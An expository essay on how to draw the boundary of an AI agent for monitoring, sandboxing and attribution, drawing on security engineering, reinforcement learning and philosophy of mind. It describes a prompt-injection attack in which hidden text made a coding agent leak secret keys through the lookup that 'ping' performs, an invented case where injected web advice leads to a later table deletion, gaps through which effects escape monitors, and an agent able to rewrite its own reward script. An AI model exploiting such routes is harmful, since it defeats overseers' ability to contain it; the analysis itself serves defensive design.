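# Whether an AI system can be given a well-defined boundary for oversight, sandboxing and attribution

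## Why do monitoring, sandboxing and attribution need a boundary?

A system boundary is a rule that fixes which parts belong to a system and the points through which the system and its surroundings affect each other. Monitoring, sandboxing and attribution for artificial intelligence (AI) all depend on a boundary, because each requires first saying what counts as the system. Monitoring means observing what an AI system does so that people or other software can step in. Sandboxing means running the system in a restricted place that limits what it can read, change or reach. Attribution means establishing which systems, people or organisations caused an outcome.

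The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the *system boundary* of an ordinary information system by authorisation. The boundary includes all the components that an official is to authorise for operation and excludes connected systems that have their own authorisation. This definition is harder to apply to an AI agent, a program in which a language model (a neural network that produces text) works through a task in many steps by running commands, reading web pages and changing files. An agent's parts often have different owners, and some exist for only a few minutes.

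### The parts of an agent

The core of an AI system is the *model*, the trained network, which consists of its weights (the numbers set by training) and the computation they define. On its own, a model takes in text and produces text. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes it as stateless because it keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the caller supplies it again. The *context* is all the text the model receives at one time: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier steps. The model cannot access anything missing from the context, as *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) points out.

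The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the context, carries out the model's requests and determines when the work stops. Those requests concern *tools*, which are functions such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, write an agent as a pair of model and harness, and then split the harness into six components:

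A = ⟨M, H⟩ = ⟨M, I_obs, C, L, I_act, S, V⟩

Here M is the model and H the harness. I_obs turns raw signals such as screenshots or terminal output into something the model can use, C manages the context, L runs the loop of observing and acting, I_act turns the model's output into operations, S stores state and files, and V checks and constrains what happens. The survey distinguishes proposing an action from executing it, which matters a good deal for oversight. A tool call from the model is a proposal, and nothing outside the text changes until the harness validates and runs it.

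The model keeps nothing from one day to the next, so an agent's memory is stored in files or a database and reaches the model again only when the harness copies it into a context. The agent is also connected to other programs and people: the developer who sets the task, websites that supply information, services that accept requests, other agents, and automatic jobs that pick up any files the agent leaves behind.

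Builders of agents disagree about where these parts begin and end. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as all the code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model, including the prompts that state a task's goals. Guo and colleagues place the goal outside the agent, with the environment. They also give memory no component of its own. The context manager selects which memories the model sees, and the store of state and files keeps the records. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists memory as a separate component that not every harness has, and treats the loop as indispensable. These are differences of emphasis for someone building an agent, but they become serious for someone who must say what the agent did. For example, Guo and colleagues assign generated files to the agent's own store, but a generated file in a folder that other programs read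 is also part of the environment.

### One deletion and four lines

An invented case shows why the choice of boundary matters. At four in the afternoon, a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up how a project prepares its test database. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment on a server with its own files and limited network access. It fetches a web page of setup advice that includes a command for clearing out old data. The agent writes a configuration file containing that command, saves it to a repository (a store of code) that several teams share, reports success and stops. At two the next morning, a build job, an automatic process that assembles and tests the software, starts on another machine outside the container. The job runs the file using its own database password and deletes a table that the company still needs. The example doesn't specify whether the web page's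 author planted the command as an attack or just gave careless advice.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's security testers published in 2026, warns that coding agents' configuration files can define commands that run outside the sandbox, and that one poisoned file in a repository can affect every user who copies it.

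There are at least four places to draw the line around "the system".

The *model line* encloses only the trained network. It suits people who study or certify a model, since the same weights may serve thousands of customers. The *run line* encloses one run (a single execution of a model in its harness on one task, from start to stop) and the container in which the tool calls take effect. The *deployment line* encloses everything that an organisation has set up to put the agent to work, including the stored memory, the passwords and permissions and, in the example, the repository and the build job that turns the agent's files into running software.

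The *shared-services line* is wider still. It includes all runs, whichever team they work for, and the services they share. This width is useful because runs can interact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal training and testing, runs the company meant to keep isolated communicated through a shared internal service. In the example, if another agent, working for a different team, had found the configuration file in the repository that evening and copied it into a second project, this line would include that agent's run too.

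| Line | What is inside | What "the system" did |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and the computation they define | Produced text, some of it in the form of tool calls. It fetched no page and wrote no file. |
| Run | Model, harness and container, from start to stop | Fetched a page, wrote a file, saved it to the repository and stopped. It deleted nothing. |
| Deployment | The run, stored memory, permissions, repository and build job | Fetched the page, saved the file and, ten hours later, deleted the table. |
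| Shared services | All runs and the services they have in common | Deleted the table and also spread the command to a second project. |

The events are the same in all four rows. A manager, an insurer or a court might well ask whether the AI system deleted the table. The answer is no under the model line and the run line, but yes under the two wider lines. More evidence about that night would not settle the question, because the rows differ only in what "system" covers.

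### What each task requires

A monitor can report only on what passes through the point it covers, so monitoring requires every relevant effect to pass through a monitored point. The harness is the obvious candidate, since tool calls go through it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which one can reconstruct a whole run. In the example, even a perfect log of this kind would end some ten hours before the deletion. A reader who knew about the build job might be alarmed by the command in the file, but anyone else would see a coding agent doing what the developer had asked.

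A monitor can also miss effects during the run. According to NVIDIA's guidance, checks inside the application can intercept a tool call and inspect its arguments, but once the call starts another process, the application cannot monitor what that process does. For example, an instruction to run the project's tests may start a script that does many other things. NVIDIA therefore recommends controls in the operating system, which cover every process in the sandbox however it started. A monitor that reads only the model's output is even more limited, because it records proposed actions that the harness may refuse and misses the effects of those it accepts.

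Sandboxing requires a list of permitted resources and something trustworthy to enforce it. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains that in computer security, a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources. Anthropic's sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code is a working example. The agent can read and write files in its current working directory but cannot modify files elsewhere. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that restricts which domains a process may contact. The operating system enforces these limits on scripts and subprocesses as well as on the agent's direct actions.

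The idea behind such enforcement goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson considered the main threat to be a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run his own programs. The report proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every request crossing a boundary against a policy and permits or refuses it. The policy can be pictured as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Any mechanism that applies the policy must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for its analysis and tests to be demonstrably complete.

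Security engineers now use *complete mediation* to mean that no request can bypass the reference monitor. Anderson showed how easily a system can fail this requirement, using the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

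The trusted computing base for such a guarantee is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. NIST defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies this idea to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program. The trusted computing base then consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. A single reference monitor may span several enforcement points, such as a network proxy and a gateway for tool calls, as long as together they check every security-relevant action before it happens.

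The paper locates the check at the agent's *action boundary*, the set of interfaces through which the agent reads files, executes commands, uses the network or updates stored state. The list of permitted actions at this boundary can still be wrong. In one attack that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses, hidden text in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and send them to an outsider. The keys travelled inside the address lookup that `ping` performs before it contacts another computer. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had allowed `ping` to run without approval.

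In the case of the deleted table, every one of these mechanisms could work as intended without preventing the deletion. The repository was on the list of permitted resources because the coding agent needed to save its code there. The agent's reference monitor checked every request at the edge of the container, and it allowed the request to save the file. The build job later sent the request to delete the table, using its own password, on a machine that the monitor did not cover.

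One of Anderson's rules is that any programs a design exempts from the check count as part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. By analogy, a build job that runs the agent's files without a check of its own is part of the sandbox's trusted computing base. An auditor who accepts the analogy has to examine the build system as well as the container, which is a much larger job than examining the container alone.

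Attribution needs a rule for which actions belong to the system. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a *principal* as the entity that receives authorisations in a computer system, and hence as the unit of accountability. In the example, the database's records would list the build job as the principal behind the deletion. The repository's records might well list the developer, because coding agents often run with the same permissions as the person using them, and then the agent would appear in neither. If the agent had its own account, the repository's records would link it to the file, but the database's records would still not link it to the deletion. To connect the two, someone has to decide whether, and for how long, an effect still belongs to the agent after another program has carried it further. How much each part contributed is a causal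 question, which can be answered only once the parts have been distinguished.

### Four tests of a well-defined boundary

"Well-defined" needs a working meaning here. The needs of monitoring, sandboxing and attribution suggest four tests, which come from no official standard.

A boundary passes the *membership* test if it is settled what is inside it. A boundary of the kind NIST describes can pass by decision, since the authorising official determines which components to include. But what counts as the system's action then depends on the paperwork. Suppose the company's build job has its own authorisation. Under NIST's rule, the job is no longer part of the deployment, so the deletion is removed from the deployment's list even though the code has not changed. Stored memory, a tool that another company operates and a file in a shared folder raise the same difficulty in a milder form.

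*Coverage* requires every relevant influence to cross the boundary at a known point, in either direction. This is stricter than complete mediation, which concerns requests. The web page came in through one known point and the configuration file left through another, so no request bypassed the boundary. But the relevant influence travelled as content inside a permitted request, and it took effect only when a different program treated that content as a command. Applying the test requires identifying the relevant influences before the damage occurs, which in this example means knowing what the build job does with files.

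*Stability* means that the boundary stays in the same place over time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes how it moved in one commercial product. The engineers first put the harness, the session log and the place where code runs into a single container. When the container failed, the session was lost. The model's code also ran in the same container as the passwords, so an attacker could get them just by getting the model to read its own environment. The engineers then moved the harness out of the container, which became one more tool for the harness to call and could not access the passwords.

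The redesign improved security and cut the median wait for the first piece of output by roughly 60 per cent, without any retraining of the model. A boundary drawn around the container would have included the harness before the redesign but not after it. The new design also lets one running agent hand a container to another, so a container can belong to different runs over its life. What lies inside a boundary can also change without a redesign. NVIDIA notes that long-running sandboxes accumulate downloaded packages, generated scripts and stored credentials, and advises operators to discard them after each task or rebuild them on a schedule.

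*Agreement* is the hardest to satisfy, because it requires one line that serves monitoring, sandboxing and attribution alike. A sandbox works best with a narrow line, which needs few checks and a small trusted computing base, so in the example the edge of the container suits it best. Monitoring for harm such as the deletion has to extend at least to the deployment. At that line the reference monitor would also need to check the build job and the database, which makes the trusted computing base larger and harder to verify. Monitoring at the shared-services line would also catch messages between runs, but that line is a poor choice for attribution because it groups the run that wrote the file with all the runs that never touched it.

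The tasks also differ in what the boundary needs to enclose. Singh and colleagues list eight elements of a sandbox for testing AI systems, with the system under test, its environment and the boundary as separate entries. Their boundary encloses both the system and its test environment, which is right for containment. Attribution requires a boundary between the two, since an investigator wants to know whether the agent or something in its environment did the damage. A company could use a different boundary for each task, but then its log would list runs, its sandbox policy would list containers and its incident report would cover a deployment. Someone would have to work out which entries in the three refer to the same event.

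## Is there one correct line between an agent and its environment?

A theory that identified one of the four lines as correct would settle the dispute over who deleted the table. Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, is the natural place to look for one because its basic definitions include a line between an agent and its environment.

### The agent as a separate machine

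These definitions begin with the set of actions an agent can send and the set of observations it can receive. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function that takes the history of actions and observations so far and returns a probability for each possible action. An environment takes the same history and returns a probability for each possible observation. The definitions are symmetric, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine which side is the one that thinks, and whoever specifies the two sets has already made that choice.

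Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls an agent of this kind *Cartesian*. In the usual formal version, according to Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, the agent is one Turing machine (an idealised computer) and the environment is another. The environment sends sensory information to the agent, and the agent sends motor commands back.

The purest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a gold standard for general intelligence. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment whose behaviour a program can approximate, and combines their predictions:

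ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here a₁ to aₜ are the agent's actions, and e₁ to eₜ are its percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. Each νᵢ is a candidate environment with weight wᵢ. In an equivalent form of the definition, shorter programs get more weight. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ, taking into account the choices it will make later.

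The double bar in the formula expresses the Cartesian assumption. The actions to its right are inputs from outside, so the candidate environments respond to them but don't need to include an explanation of how they are produced. No term in the formula represents the machine that computes the sum.

### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, Demski and Garrabrant object that real agents are not in this position. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she has to model. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store even one complete hypothesis about it, and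 her own decision is one of the facts about it.

Emmy is also made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can alter or destroy the process that does her thinking. Arbital gives an example of each. Eating a certain kind of mushroom changes how a person thinks, not just the input they receive. Dropping an anvil on one's own head smashes the brain and ends all further observations, rather than just producing the sight of an anvil or a pain signal. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* counts such events as violations of the boundary, because nothing in a Cartesian universe can kill the agent or modify its processing.

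A software agent can alter itself or shut itself down by acting on its environment. A coding agent can change how it will behave tomorrow by editing the instructions its harness will load then, and it shuts itself down if it stops the process in which its harness is running.

Copies of an agent cause a different difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, each might think it controls one action or two, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why AIXI fails here. AIXI considers only environments that programs can approximate, and programs can't approximate AIXI itself in the same way, so it never considers an environment that contains another AIXI.

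Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the most direct repair. It replaces the formula above with a single distribution over the combined sequence of actions and percepts, so that the same laws must explain both. The repaired predictor can fail even when each percept just repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some action sequences in this environment, the probability it assigns to the true percepts falls towards zero, whereas AIXI's stays above a fixed positive level. This is a worst case, and they don't know whether the repaired agent would ever choose those actions. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment.

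Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about *reflective AIXI*, in which the agent and the candidate environments share access to an idealised oracle, so that an environment can contain agents of the same kind. This model still assumes unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, modelling the agent as only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. We seem to need some line between an agent and its environment to learn much about the agent from a theory, even if there is no such line in the physical world.

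### What changes when the line moves

Designers of learning systems move the line quite freely. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of course notes on reinforcement learning, describes the boundary as the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, and says it can be drawn in different places for different purposes. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) worked out what depends on the choice. He starts with a program that learns to play video games from the screen. Engineers commonly shrink the image before the program receives it. One can treat this step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the program runs the same way.

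A small game, adapted from an example in Jiang's appendix, shows the effect. In each round a lamp lights up red or green with equal probability, and the player presses one of two buttons. Pressing the left button on red or the right button on green gives a reward of 1, and a wrong press gives nothing. A converter turns the camera's picture grey before the learning program receives it, which makes the two colours look identical.

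| Quantity | Converter belongs to the agent | Converter belongs to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Observation that crosses the boundary | Red or green | Grey |
| Value of pressing left | 1 on red, 0 on green | 0.5 |
| Best rule | Left on red, right on green | Any rule |
| Average reward of the best rule | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average reward of always pressing left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learning program's estimate for pressing left | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

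The second row is the optimal value function, usually written Q*, which gives the expected reward for taking an action in a given situation and acting optimally afterwards. It changes with the boundary, and so do the best rule and the best achievable reward. The reward of a fixed behaviour doesn't change, because anyone can estimate it by running the player and averaging the results. The learning program's estimate also stays the same, since the program receives the same grey pictures and rewards in both cases.

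How far the player falls short of the best possible performance therefore depends on where the evaluator draws the line between agent and environment. A player who always presses left falls short by 0.5 if the converter is part of the agent, but plays perfectly if it is part of the environment.

Mathematical guarantees can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. Jiang considers a case with two equally likely situations and a single action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. Because only one action is available, the average reward must be 0.5. Yet a standard theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.5 under one boundary and only −0.5 under the other, where the learner's prediction counts as wrong in both situations.

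Demonstrations from an expert can also become useless. Suppose an earlier move in the lamp game could make red come up nine times out of ten. A player who sees only grey should make that move and then press left. An expert who sees the colours wins every round without the earlier move, so a record of the expert's play may never include the move the other player needs to learn.

More data may not help identify the right description. Jiang proves that for any sample size there are problems in which no algorithm does appreciably better than chance at telling whether the learner's set of candidate functions contains Q*. If no situation in the log repeats, a reward that depends on a hidden detail looks like a coin toss. Someone who could return to the same situation and try again could tell the difference, but what counts as "the same situation" depends on the boundary. In the lamp game, restoring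 the computer's whole memory also restores the colour, so pressing the left button is rewarded either every time or never. Recreating only the grey picture draws a new colour, so pressing the left button is rewarded half the time. The rule that an algorithm behaves the same under either boundary therefore doesn't hold for planning methods that rewind a simulator to compare moves.

Jiang proposes stating assumptions and guarantees that hold wherever the line is drawn, and does this for one representative learning algorithm. An overseer can apply the same idea to incident reports. In the coding agent example, the time of the deletion and the password the build job used are the same under all four lines. The overseer could record these facts first and state separately which line the report uses to describe what "the system" did.

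### Four choices behind the word "agent"

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from value functions to agency, the capacity of a system to steer outcomes toward a goal. They start from a definition, due largely to the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors, under which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice, and that the four choices together form a *reference frame*.

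Abel and colleagues use "individuality" to mean having a boundary. An observer has to say which entity is under discussion before measuring anything about it, and most agents allow several plausible answers. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, citing a memoir by Oskar Klein. Whether a stick counts as part of what the person holding it acts and observes with may depend on the activity. Someone who taps the pavement with the stick feels the pavement through it, but would feel the stick itself by running a thumb along it. Their technical support for specifying the entity first is Jiang's work, in which key quantities change with the boundary.

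Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables an observer uses to describe cause and effect. A bird acts when it flaps its wings, but a wall hardly acts when a wrecking ball knocks it down. For less obvious cases, Abel and colleagues rely on Zachary Kenton and colleagues' work on causal tests for agents, in which one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the division in a causal model between an agent's own variables and external ones as specific to each agent.

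An observer can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that temperature as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Inferring rewards from behaviour has the same weakness, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. To separate meaningful goals from empty ones, the observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for explanations that are simple or that predict well.

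Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any difference between its responses counts, since different inputs produce different responses, but not if only a change in the rule that maps inputs to responses counts.

Abel and colleagues conclude from these premises that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They call the argument philosophical and offer no formal proof or mathematical definition of a frame. The premise about causes is only that two plausible choices disagree in some cases, while the one about goals covers nearly all systems. The argument therefore allows for systems that get the same verdict under every plausible frame. A person and a rock may well both be such systems.

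The premise about boundaries matters most for oversight, because a company can't log and confine a program without deciding where the program ends. It can do both without deciding whether the program has goals.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a stick or a notebook can be part of the person who uses it. If they had a general answer, the choice of boundary would be less free than Abel and colleagues suppose. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the mind can extend beyond the body. One of their examples is the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together and often rotate a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. Rotating it by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time needed to select the button, compared with about 1,000 in the imagination. Clark and Chalmers say that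 a process that would count as thinking in the head should also count as thinking outside it.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known case concerns two people who walk to a museum on 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the entry guides him in the same way that her memory guides her. They say his case is convincing because he consults the notebook constantly, can get at the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary. They accept that there may be no definite answer about whether someone has the belief in intermediate cases, where only some of these features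 are present.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that something can be coupled to a system without being part of it. The neurons that make a muscle contract, for example, are closely coupled to it but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive, though they admit that cognitive psychology has no well-established one. They propose that cognition involves representations whose meaning doesn't derive from social convention. Written words don't meet this condition and, in their view, neither does the notebook.

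Their logical point is correct, and it applies to any argument that goes straight from heavy use to membership. It is less clear that Clark and Chalmers argue this way, since they appeal to the notebook's role as well as its connection to the person using it. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. Adams and Maher would ask whether the whole system takes responsibility for the meaning of what it does.

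*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measures the coupling between simple learning programs and their environment. The agents were trained to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, and some could see a path drawn on the ground while others could not. An agent with 16 adjustable numbers for each action, which saw the shortest path, earned more reward than one with 64 that saw no path. Martin and colleagues take the difference of 48 as an upper limit on how much memory the first agent had moved into its environment. In another test, the agents left a fading trail as they walked, and one size of agent clearly benefited from it.

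Unlike the shortest path, the trail is a fair counterpart to Otto's notebook, because the agent made it. The experimenters drew the shortest path, which led to a goal the agent had never visited. Even fixed landmarks produced some of the effect. The method measures how much an agent gains from its surroundings, whether from a diary or a street sign. Adams and Aizawa could accept all the results and still deny that the path was part of the agent.

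Neither side of this dispute supplies a line for AI systems. Adams and Aizawa designed their mark to separate brains from tools, so it doesn't separate a model's weights from its memory files, which are both stored on computers. The criteria from Otto's case partly sort an agent's surroundings. A file of notes that the harness copies into every context meets the first three, while a web page that the agent reads once does not. But Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has slipped into his notebook. This case matters most to a security team, because the automatic trust that makes the notes look like part of the agent also gives an attacker a reason to tamper with them.

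### Does relative mean arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to a frame. Speed is also relative to a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 has a speed of 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone with a stopwatch can check them. Observers on the train and the platform can convert one figure into the other by adding or subtracting the train's speed, and they will agree on the distance between two passengers.

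Once someone has fixed a frame, measurements of agency can be as objective as those of speed. Jiang has also identified some quantities that stay the same when the boundary moves. But there is no general rule for converting a judgement made in one frame into a judgement made in another, so two investigators who drew the line around different parts can't simply translate their findings and have to go back to the events.

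"Arbitrary" can mean that the facts alone don't force a choice, or that there is no reason to prefer any choice. Abel and colleagues' arguments support the first, weaker meaning. They speak of *plausible* boundaries, which implies a standard that rules others out, and they suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Bohr, whose example of the stick they borrow, apparently did not want to give up objectivity either. In his view of quantum physics, mutually exclusive descriptions may each be necessary. Halvorson (2025) argues in *Niels Bohr* that this view was an attempt to preserve objectivity by stating the conditions under which each description has a clear meaning.

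An overseer can therefore choose a frame for a particular purpose, much as the authorising official does under NIST's definition, and it is best to do so before any measurement or incident. Otherwise, the seller of the player in the lamp game could count the converter as part of the environment and advertise perfect play. The owner of a coding agent could also exclude the build job from the agent after that job had deleted a table.

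A company can settle what belongs to an AI system by defining the system. If it defines the system as the model, the harness and the container, then the build job is outside, and anyone who disagrees is proposing a different definition. The definition may need revising, though. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding of its environment grow, so a line drawn at the limit of control would move too.

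Whether the boundary covers every interaction between the agent and its environment remains an open question, because the answer depends on how the system actually works. A company may declare that its agent affects the world only through tool calls and learns about it only through their results, but that declaration won't prevent another program from changing the harness's instructions or shutting the harness down.

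In reinforcement learning, for example, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* always places the calculation of the reward outside the agent, on the grounds that it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. In the formal model, this definition is enough to keep the calculation out of the agent's control, but on a real computer the calculation might be a test script in a folder that the agent can edit. The agent could then rewrite the script, even though the script is still outside the agent by definition.

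## Can the boundary be found by measurement?

Finding out which parts of an AI system can affect which others requires examining the system as it runs. Researchers in two lines of work hope to find the boundary itself this way. In one, they look for a layer of variables that carries everything passing between the inside and the outside. In the other, they change the consequences of the system's actions and look for parts that behave differently as a result. Both methods should suit software, since engineers can log much of what a program does and rerun it under altered conditions.

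### A layer that screens off the outside

The layer is a *Markov blanket*, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning under uncertainty. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside, or about the outside by looking at the inside.

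A chain of three variables, each with two possible values, is enough to check the condition by hand. Suppose a remote server (the outside) is up half the time. An agent receives a status report (the blanket) that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the agent's plan (the inside) agrees with the report 80 per cent of the time. The table covers the half of all reports that read "up".

| Server | Plan assumes | Probability, together with an "up" report | Probability given an "up" report | Product of the separate probabilities |
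|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Up | Down | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Down | Up | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Down | Down | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The last two columns agree in every row, and by symmetry they also agree when the report is "down", so the report is a Markov blanket. If we ignore the report, the server and the plan are related. Both are "up" 37 per cent of the time, whereas two unrelated variables with the same averages would both be "up" 25 per cent of the time.

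Suppose that half the time the agent ignores the report and reads a shared file that holds the server's true state. After an "up" report, the plan assumes "up" with probability 0.9 if the server is up and 0.4 if it is down, which averages 0.85. The server and the plan are both "up" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the product of the separate probabilities is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the equation fails. An overseer with enough records could conclude that something besides the report connects the agent to the server, even without knowing that the file exists.

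In a larger network, the Markov blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. John, a neighbour, promises to phone if he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The alarm and the tinnitus form the blanket of his call. Anyone who knows both can predict the call without knowing whether a burglar or a cat was in the house.

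The blanket includes the other causes of an effect because they are competing explanations for it. For example, either movement in the house or a power surge can set off the alarm. Once the alarm has sounded, learning that there was a surge makes it less likely that anything moved, so the surge is part of the movement's blanket.

### From a statistical tool to the edge of a cell

The neuroscientist Karl Friston used this tool in a theory of what separates a living thing from its environment. His *free energy principle* is a mathematical framework in which anything that persists as a distinct thing behaves as if it were inferring the hidden causes of what it senses. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr define a thing as whatever has internal states, external states and a Markov blanket between them. They divide the blanket into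 sensory states, which the internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which the external states do not directly influence. In their illustration of a bacterium, the sensory states belong to the membrane and the active states to the filaments underneath it.

Friston's best-known demonstration is a computer simulation from 2013, which Bruineberg and colleagues reconstruct step by step. Particles drift in a fluid and affect one another through short-range forces, and a third of them can't exert any electrochemical force on the rest. Once the particles settle into a blob, the analyst records in a grid which particles affect which. The analyst then uses a standard mathematical method to pick out the eight most densely connected particles and declares these the inside. The rule for blankets determines which particles form the next layer, the blanket, and everything else is the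 outside. When the analyst colours the particles by category, the blanket surrounds the inside much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

The picture depends on several choices the analyst made, including the decision to put eight particles on the inside. Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that the grid records only the electrochemical forces, not the Newtonian ones, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would produce a very different grid. The blanket's ring shape is unsurprising, since all the forces are short-range.

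### Influence that bypasses the blanket

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, adapted the idea to define a violation of a boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an online summary of Critch's work, describes a person, the person's boundary and the environment as three processes running in parallel. The environment and the person's inner state affect each other only through the boundary. For example, light reaches the eye, which sends signals to the brain, and a decision moves the hand, which acts on the environment.

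Critch calls direct influence of the environment on the inside *infiltration*, and direct influence of the inside on the environment *exfiltration*. A virus entering the body in a way the person can't control is infiltration, and mind-reading would be exfiltration. The summary defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human being's Markov blanket. Real blankets always leak a little, so Critch measures the degree of infiltration using *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the server example, the mutual information between server and plan, given the report, is zero without the shared file and about 0.09 bits with it.

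Critch's proposal is meant to protect people from AI systems, but an overseer could apply the same measure to an AI system. Infiltration would mean that something had changed the agent's behaviour without passing through the harness, and exfiltration would mean that the agent had affected something without a recorded tool call. Both would be failures of the coverage test, and measuring them in bits would show how serious they were.

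The measure doesn't detect harm that arrives through a permitted channel. A commenter on the summary objects that knowing an attacker can get in only through the channels already counted is little help. The web page that led to the table's deletion reached the model through an ordinary tool call, so by this measure there was no infiltration. The measure would also miss a lie that talks a person into something, because the lie arrives through ordinary hearing.

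### Too many blankets

A system usually has many Markov blankets. If the server's report passes through a network proxy and then into the agent's context, both the proxy's copy and the text in the context can satisfy the equation, as long as nothing bypasses them. A coding agent has similar layers at the model's input, the edge of the container and the gateway to the deployment. These correspond roughly to three of the four boundaries in the deleted-table case, so all three could pass the test without settling the dispute.

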